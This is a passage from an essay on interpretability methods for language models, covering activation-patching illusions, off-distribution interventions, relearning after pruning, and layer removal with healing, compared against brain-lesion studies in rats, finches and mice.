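A researcher can also change just one aspect of a component's activity. This activity is a list of numbers, and a feature of the text, such as which name comes first, may correspond to a weighted sum of them, called a direction. To patch a direction, the researcher sets it to its value on another input and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. If the model then behaves as if the feature had changed, researchers usually conclude that the direction carries that feature.

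Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this conclusion can be wrong, because a patch can open a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x and has three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals x. Unit h₁ holds x but does not affect the output. Unit h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Only h₃ passes x to the output. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches values from a run on an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1.

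| State of the network | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Intact, input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with h₃ patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the sum of h₁ and h₂ patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch has to raise h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5, which it does by adding 2 to each unit. This changes the output just as patching h₃ does, but it works by setting h₂ to 2, a value that no ordinary input produces.

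Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They trained a search method to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP that, when patched, would make the model act as if the two names in the sentence had swapped places. They compared it with a direction in the residual stream just after that layer. Each percentage is the share of the correct name's lead that the patch removed. Above 100%, the model favoured the wrong name on average.

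| What they patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

If the MLP direction carried the signal, removing its disconnected part should have made little difference, because that part can't affect the output by itself. Patching the whole layer even increased the lead slightly. The direction in the residual stream, by contrast, passed both checks.

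MLP layers can have many disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 internal values, but its output to the residual stream has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal activity have no effect on the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction to patch after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that such a patch need not depend on anything the layer has learned.

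They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. They also showed that some methods of editing a model's factual knowledge make nearly the same change as such a patch. Successfully editing a fact in one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact there.

### Objections to the "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call these directions interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue mainly that h₃ would also be an illusion by the same test. Raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the toy network's output unchanged, so h₃ partly overlaps with a disconnected direction. When Wu and colleagues remove that overlap and patch what remains, the output rises only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect.

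This result depends on the length of the direction. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues leave it short. They say that restoring it to standard length, as the original code did, would make h₃ look even worse. In this network it does the reverse: the patch sets the three units to 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 5, the full effect. The suspicious combination of h₁ and h₂ also keeps its full effect when restored to standard length. Without that step it keeps 40%, more than h₃ does. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails on the toy network, but for a somewhat different reason. The network has only one output, so only one direction can affect it. An MLP layer with 768 outputs doesn't have this problem, and the whole-layer patch in GPT-2 Small is separate evidence.

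Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They warn that a large percentage drop in the lead can be trivial if the lead was tiny, but the average lead here was about 3.5, which corresponds to odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. Removing 46.7% of it would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components contribute to this signal, so one of them could matter without changing the answer by itself.

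In the experiment on facts, each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so the search may only have found a way to force one particular answer. This is less of a concern in the name experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for the test.

Part of the dispute is about how to describe the same network. The toy network's output can also be written as x − x + x, where the first two terms come from the sum and the difference of h₁ and h₂. Patching the sum changes only the first term, so patching in 5 when x is 1 gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In this description, the sum direction was already active before the patch, but the difference direction cancelled it, much like the counterweights in larger models. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible, but doubt that strong signals often cancel almost exactly. They expect to find directions like this in any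 MLP layer between two components that communicate, and it would be surprising if all those layers were actually involved. Under either description, the patch puts the network in a state that no ordinary input produces.

### Measuring how unusual a state is

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common ways of changing a model's internal activity and found that all three pushed the activity outside its normal range.

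Replacement values taken from real inputs can still put a model in a state that never normally occurs. Suppose a layer has two units, and its normal states fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. A researcher who takes the first unit's value from the state (1, 0) and the second unit's value from (0, 1) creates the state (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre, even though each value is normal on its own. Resample ablation can have the same problem when it replaces one component's output and leaves the others alone.

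Grant and colleagues argue that whether an unusual state is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If nothing later in the model responds to the difference, the state doesn't undermine a claim about how that layer affects the output. But an unusual state may also activate hidden pathways. They built a small network in which a patch moves inputs from category B to category A. For one of the two kinds of input, the patch succeeds only by activating a unit that is silent on every natural example of both categories. In an extended version, the network normally never gives a third answer when a context signal is below 1, but after the patch it does so whenever the signal is above 0.75. A researcher who tested only weaker signals would miss this change. These examples prove that the problem can occur, but they don't show how often it misleads researchers who study real language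 models.

Grant and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, which penalises the search for directions when patching takes the model far from its natural states. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the patched states more natural without making the patches less accurate. In a synthetic task, directions trained this way also worked better on categories outside their training set. They caution that keeping patched states closer to natural ones reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

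Their work supports Makelov and colleagues' concern, since dormant directions become active only in unusual states. It also makes the word "illusion" less important, because a patch that is misleading evidence for one claim may be acceptable evidence for another.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score the quality of answers, turns this idea into an automatic warning. It records the mean and spread of each component's normal activity and flags any patched value whose distance from the mean exceeds 2. It labels a flagged value "pernicious" if the patch has at least a tenth of the effect the researcher was trying to explain. The formula needs adjusting for large components because the distance grows with the number of values. An ordinary state with 768 values would typically be about 28 from the mean. The label is also a poor guide to which results are wrong,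 since a patch to the right target should have a large effect too.

### An off-target effect that does not fade

Damage from an unusual replacement value closely resembles an off-target effect in a brain. Zero ablation can remove a steady input that later components need to work, just as muscimol in Nif removed such an input to HVC. Inserting a misleading value is more like the pulse of red light that made rats' motor cortex fire at the wrong moment and disrupted a skill that rats can perform without a motor cortex.

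In the finches, HVC readjusted within days of the loss of Nif. A model with fixed weights can't readjust, so repeating a run with the same text and replacement value will produce the same damage. Researchers therefore can't distinguish an off-target effect from a real loss of information by waiting for recovery, but trying other replacement values can help.

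## What retraining after ablation adds to the comparison with brains

Researchers can let a model readjust after an ablation by training it further. Ablation with retraining is closer to a permanent lesion than ablation alone, because an animal usually has days or weeks to recover from a lesion before its first test. Most experiments with retraining come from work on pruning, which permanently deletes parts of a model to make it smaller or to remove something it has learned.

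### Relearning place names

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, pruned three small models: DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They first fine-tuned each one, which means training an already trained model further for a specific purpose. Here the purpose was to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then followed these steps:

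1. Rank the model's neurons by how differently they respond to place names and to other words.
2. Delete the top half of the ranking by setting those neurons' weights to zero.
3. Retrain the model on the same task for up to eight epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.
4. Rank the neurons again to see which ones now respond to place names.

The table gives F1 scores averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

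| Stage | DistilBERT without its place-name neurons | DistilGPT2 without its place-name neurons | DistilGPT2 without randomly chosen neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| Just after pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of the skill and regained most of it within two epochs, or about 30,000 sentences. The original fine-tuning had taken only three epochs, so the model may have needed almost as much practice to relearn the task as to learn it, although Lo and colleagues call the recovery rapid. The recovery therefore gives little reason to think the surviving neurons already held a spare copy of the skill. Comparing the two learning curves epoch by epoch would be a better test.

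The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Deleting the place-name neurons lowered its score by only 11%, while deleting the same number of random neurons halved it. Lo and colleagues say they expected this because random neurons probably don't capture coherent concepts. But if the top-ranked neurons matter most to the task, deleting them should have lowered the score more. The score also rose above its starting level during retraining, so some of the apparent recovery must be ordinary learning that three epochs of training had not completed. Training an intact copy for eight more epochs would show how much the score rises from further training alone.

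Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept moved to earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons that respond most to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. But in GPT-2, these neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across layers, and the last layer's share rose from 1% to 11%. For DistilGPT2, Lo and colleagues report the last layer's share before pruning as 26% in one comparison and 7% in another, so it is hard to tell whether random pruning causes a different shift. Neurons are also ranked relative to each other, so some will always come near the top, however weakly they respond.

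Single neurons help show how the relearning worked. Before pruning, the five words that most activated one DistilBERT neuron included "Bronze", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs of retraining, they included "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". The neuron had taken on part of the lost function while keeping its old one, much as surviving cells in a damaged brain area may do. Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons like this were "primed" because they already responded to related words, but they caution that the relationship is unclear. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept responding to similar words whether or not they had started responding to place names.

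### Removing layers and healing the cut

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from seven open models with 32 to 80 layers. For each block size, they found the block whose input and output were most alike, deleted it, and connected the layers on either side. The layer after the cut then received input that differed from what it had received in training. To "heal" this mismatch, they trained a small set of extra weights in the remaining MLP layers for 5,000 steps, on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

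The models answered multiple-choice questions about general knowledge almost as well as before until they had lost about 20% of their layers, for the Qwen models, or 45 to 55%, for the Llama-2 models. Beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply to the level of guessing. Healing improved these scores only modestly, but it made a large difference to next-token prediction, which then worsened slowly and steadily as more layers were removed instead of collapsing to guessing at about the same point.

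Gromov and colleagues also tried a cruder pruning method on Llama-2-70B. They deleted the deepest layers, except the last, without checking how similar the layers' inputs and outputs were. Accuracy on the knowledge questions quickly fell to near guessing. After healing, accuracy was about as high as when they chose the block by similarity. They conclude that healing repairs the damage at the cut and does not add knowledge.

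This is a good argument, because general web text would be an inefficient way to teach a model the specific facts it had just lost. The knowledge must mostly have been in the remaining layers, which could not use it until their input again resembled what they were trained on. The finches that lost Nif similarly recovered their song before singing it again. The model was retrained to predict text, without particular practice at the questions, so the role of the deleted layers in answering them looks largely permissive. This does not hold for other tasks, since Llama-2-70B got worse at school mathematics and common-sense reasoning when it lost any layers. Gromov and colleagues did not trace which of the remaining layers changed to restore next-token prediction.

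Healing is still a poor counterpart to homeostatic recovery, because fine-tuning adjusts weights according to errors in the model's predictions, whereas a neuron can return to its usual activity level without information about whether the song is right. Li and Janson also chose their optimised constant by measuring errors, but it comes closer in one respect because it is the same for every text. It can therefore make up for a missing background input without relearning anything that depends on the text. In GPT-2 Small, it avoided most of the damage that zero ablation did to a typical component's task, so repairing that damage required no relearning.

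Newer work suggests that retraining hides the differences between layers only when a small share of them is deleted. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares three ways of choosing which layers to delete, each followed by up to ten epochs of retraining. With 25% of the layers deleted, models did almost equally well with every method, and even random choice was competitive. With 50% deleted, the choice mattered a great deal.

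| How the researchers chose the layers | Average score after losing 25% | Average score after losing 50% |
|---|---|---|
| By their effect on accuracy | 60.5% | 42.2% |
| By the similarity of their input and output | 59.6% | 31.2% |
| At random | Competitive with the others | 20.5% |

The researchers used the test results to pick the best epoch, which they acknowledge is not ideal, so all of these scores may be slightly too high. Still, someone who had only the results at 25% might wrongly conclude that the layers were interchangeable. This is the same mistake as concluding that a brain area does nothing because an animal recovers without it.

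### An argument by analogy

The experiments on rats and finches invite an argument about language models:

1. Briefly silencing a brain area overstates its role, because the rest of the brain has no time to recover.
2. Ablating a component gives the rest of the model no time to recover.
3. So ablation overstates the component's role.

The first premise fits Nif and probably motor cortex in the lever task, but it isn't a general rule. MT probably does supply information about motion, and the effect of silencing it faded within a session, so silencing was more likely to understate its role than overstate it.

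The second premise is true of learning but not of compensation, because self-repair happens within the same pass through the text. In GPT-2 Small and Chinchilla, self-repair made the ablated parts seem to contribute less than they did, which is the opposite of the argument's conclusion.

Ablation can still overstate a component's role when the replacement value disturbs later components. A rough account of the measured loss has three parts:

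measured loss = contribution lost − compensation + damage from the replacement value

The table applies this to three hypothetical components. (In a real model, the parts would interact and not simply add up.)

| Contribution lost | Compensation | Damage from the replacement value | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

The last row describes a component that makes the model worse at the task. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports such components in the language model SmolLM3. Removing a few attention heads raised its arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5% on questions not used to choose the heads. Similar removals raised its scores on three other tasks by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. The researchers were looking for heads whose removal would help, so these results don't show how common such heads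 are.

We therefore can't use the analogy to predict the direction of the error. But the possible cause does carry over from the finches. A sudden change can put the remaining parts into a state they don't handle well, whether or not they needed the missing information.

Performance after retraining measures how well the rest of the model can replace a component, not how much the intact model used it. DistilBERT scored 0.928 after relearning the task without half of its neurons, but that doesn't mean the intact model hardly used those neurons.

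### Errors that need no plasticity

Some errors occur even in systems that cannot relearn or adjust to compensate. The Atari chip that Jonas and Kording simulated is the clearest example, because its transistors behave in a fixed way and engineers know how every part works.

Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor by forcing it to stay switched on, rather than by removing it. A transistor that is stuck on can connect parts of a circuit that should be separate at that moment, so it may send false signals as well as fail to do its own job. This resembles an ablation with a misleading replacement value. Some of the 1,560 single-transistor lesions that stopped all three games may have done so by disrupting other parts of the chip. Forcing each transistor off as well would help to show which ones. The method would also make a transistor look irrelevant if it is normally on at the important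 moments.

Their test of the chip's behaviour was also narrow. A game counted as working if the chip drew the game's first frame, so a transistor needed only later in the game would appear to do nothing. Disabling any one of another 200 transistors stopped two games, and disabling any one of 186 others stopped just one, as with the supposed "Donkey Kong transistor".

Even if a system does not change after it is damaged, researchers can draw at least three kinds of false conclusion. They can name a part after the task that failed, dismiss a part because the test was too narrow, or mistake damage from a replacement value for the loss of a function. Another error, mistaking a substitute that developed after the loss for the original, requires plasticity.

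Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would reveal more if experimenters could control which code the chip was running, for example by making it repeat one mathematical operation. Language model researchers do something similar when they use a narrow set of prompts, such as the sentences with two names. Jonas and Kording also consider a stricter standard, that someone understands a part when they can describe its inputs and outputs well enough to build a replacement. McDougall and colleagues partly tested their account of head 10.7 this way by deleting everything it does except copy suppression, which provided a kind of evidence that ablation alone can't.

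### What researchers can control

Language models are much easier to experiment on than brains, and the differences affect what an ablation can show.

| | Brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Plasticity | Always present, though experimenters can limit practice | Absent unless researchers train the model, and they can choose which weights may change |
| Recurrence | Areas send signals back to the areas that drive them | Within a single prediction, signals pass only to later layers |
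| Exact repetition | No two trials are identical | The same text gives the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences |
| Holding later parts fixed | Not possible for a whole area with current methods | Routine |

Signals in a language model flow one way, so layers before an ablation can't respond to it, and researchers know in advance which components could compensate. In a brain, the areas that send signals to the damaged one may change too. The difference shrinks when a model writes a long answer. Each word it produces becomes part of its input, so an ablation that alters one word can affect every layer from then on. The ablation experiments on names and facts measured only the next token, so they would miss this effect.

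Because researchers can repeat an experiment on a model exactly, they can control it much more closely than any experiment on animals. A collapsing step could surprise the rats on the obstacle course only once, but researchers can reload a model and repeat its first encounter with an input as often as they like. They can also make two identical copies of a model, ablate a component in only one, and retrain both on the same text.

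Holding later parts fixed separates a component's direct effect from the changes that follow in those parts. If Otchy and colleagues had been able to keep HVC's activity normal while silencing Nif, they could have tested whether Nif affects song only through HVC. Gong and colleagues did the equivalent in GPT-2 Small when they froze the backup heads. However, freezing some components while changing others can put the model in an unnatural state.

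### Published comparisons of the two fields

Some researchers have argued that people who study AI models should learn from neuroscience. In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) discuss permanent brain damage, temporary inactivation and ablation together, as ways to test whether a component is necessary for a function. They warn that unobserved factors can confound manipulations of the brain, and describe double dissociations as stronger evidence than single ones. Their discussion does not consider cases where temporary and permanent methods give different results.

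He and colleagues describe self-repair as an obstacle to fixing models, because changing a component may not have the expected effect if the rest of the model compensates. Self-repair also undermines the test of necessity. He and colleagues note that swapping activity between inputs is often technically infeasible in brains.

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that many studies have a different weakness. These studies use ablation or patching to locate a component that affects behaviour, then treat this as an explanation without saying what operation the component performs. They make the usual leap from finding that a behaviour depends on a component to concluding that the component computes something the behaviour needs. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues cite work in which locating a fact in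 a model's middle layers did not mean that researchers could effectively edit it there.

Vilas and colleagues base their comparison mainly on attempts to locate functions in the brain and to interpret recordings, and less on lesions. But one of their recommendations applies directly to lesions and ablations. They call for "severe tests", which would probably expose a wrong explanation, and suggest trying methods on systems whose design is known. The Atari chip and the tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues used are two such systems, but neither changed after the damage, so neither could show how well a method works when a system recovers. Testing that would take a system that researchers can both understand and retrain.

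### A three-stage test for a model

Quintana and colleagues silenced mouse visual cortex briefly, then throughout whole sessions, then briefly again. A similar test on a language model could work like this:

1. Ablate a component with the weights fixed and measure how much performance falls.
2. Keep the component ablated and train the rest of the model until performance stops improving.
3. Restore the component with its old weights and train the whole model again. Ablate the component from time to time, but only for tests in which no weights change.

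Ablating the component again at the very start of stage 3 returns the model to exactly the state it was in at the end of stage 2, so it will perform well whatever the explanation. The equivalent result in mice was informative because mice can change what they rely on between one trial and the next. In the model, the useful result is whether ablation impairs performance again after more training with the component in place.

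| What changed in stage 2 | Effect of ablation late in stage 3 |
|---|---|
| The rest of the model adjusted to the loss of a steady input | Little harm if the adjustment lasts; if it doesn't, zero ablation does harm but a suitable constant does not |
| Other components learned the function and kept it | Little harm with any replacement value |
| Other components learned the function, but the model went back to relying on the original | Harm even with the best constant |

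The test needs at least two controls. One is an identical copy that goes through the same amount of training with nothing ablated, because the roles of components shift during ordinary training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested how well models work out the meaning of ambiguous words at different points in their training. In a model with 14 million parameters, ablating one head impaired this ability early in training, while ablating another head in the same layer impaired it later. *Thinking Sparks!* also describes new heads becoming active when developers train a finished model to reason. The other control is a copy that loses a randomly chosen component of the same size, because random pruning can do more damage than targeted pruning, as it did in the DistilGPT2 result.

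Stage 3 also shouldn't copy the mouse experiment too closely. The light came on in about a third of the trials while the mice could still learn. Training a model with the component removed for a third of the texts would act like dropout and might teach the model to work without it.

The name movers in GPT-2 Small would be a sensible place to start, because researchers already know many of the heads that respond to their loss. Leaving sentences with two names out of the training text in stage 2 would show whether the skill can return without specific practice. The test could also check lesion inference itself. Researchers could ablate some components that supply information and others that supply only a steady input, after telling them apart in the intact model by swapping activity between inputs. If performance reliably recovered faster after loss of the second kind, or recovered without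 specific practice, that would support treating such recovery in animals as evidence of a permissive role.

Lo et al. and Gromov et al. ran versions of the first two stages but did not put the deleted parts back. Nobody seems to have published all three stages, although the pruning literature is large and someone may have run a similar test for another purpose.
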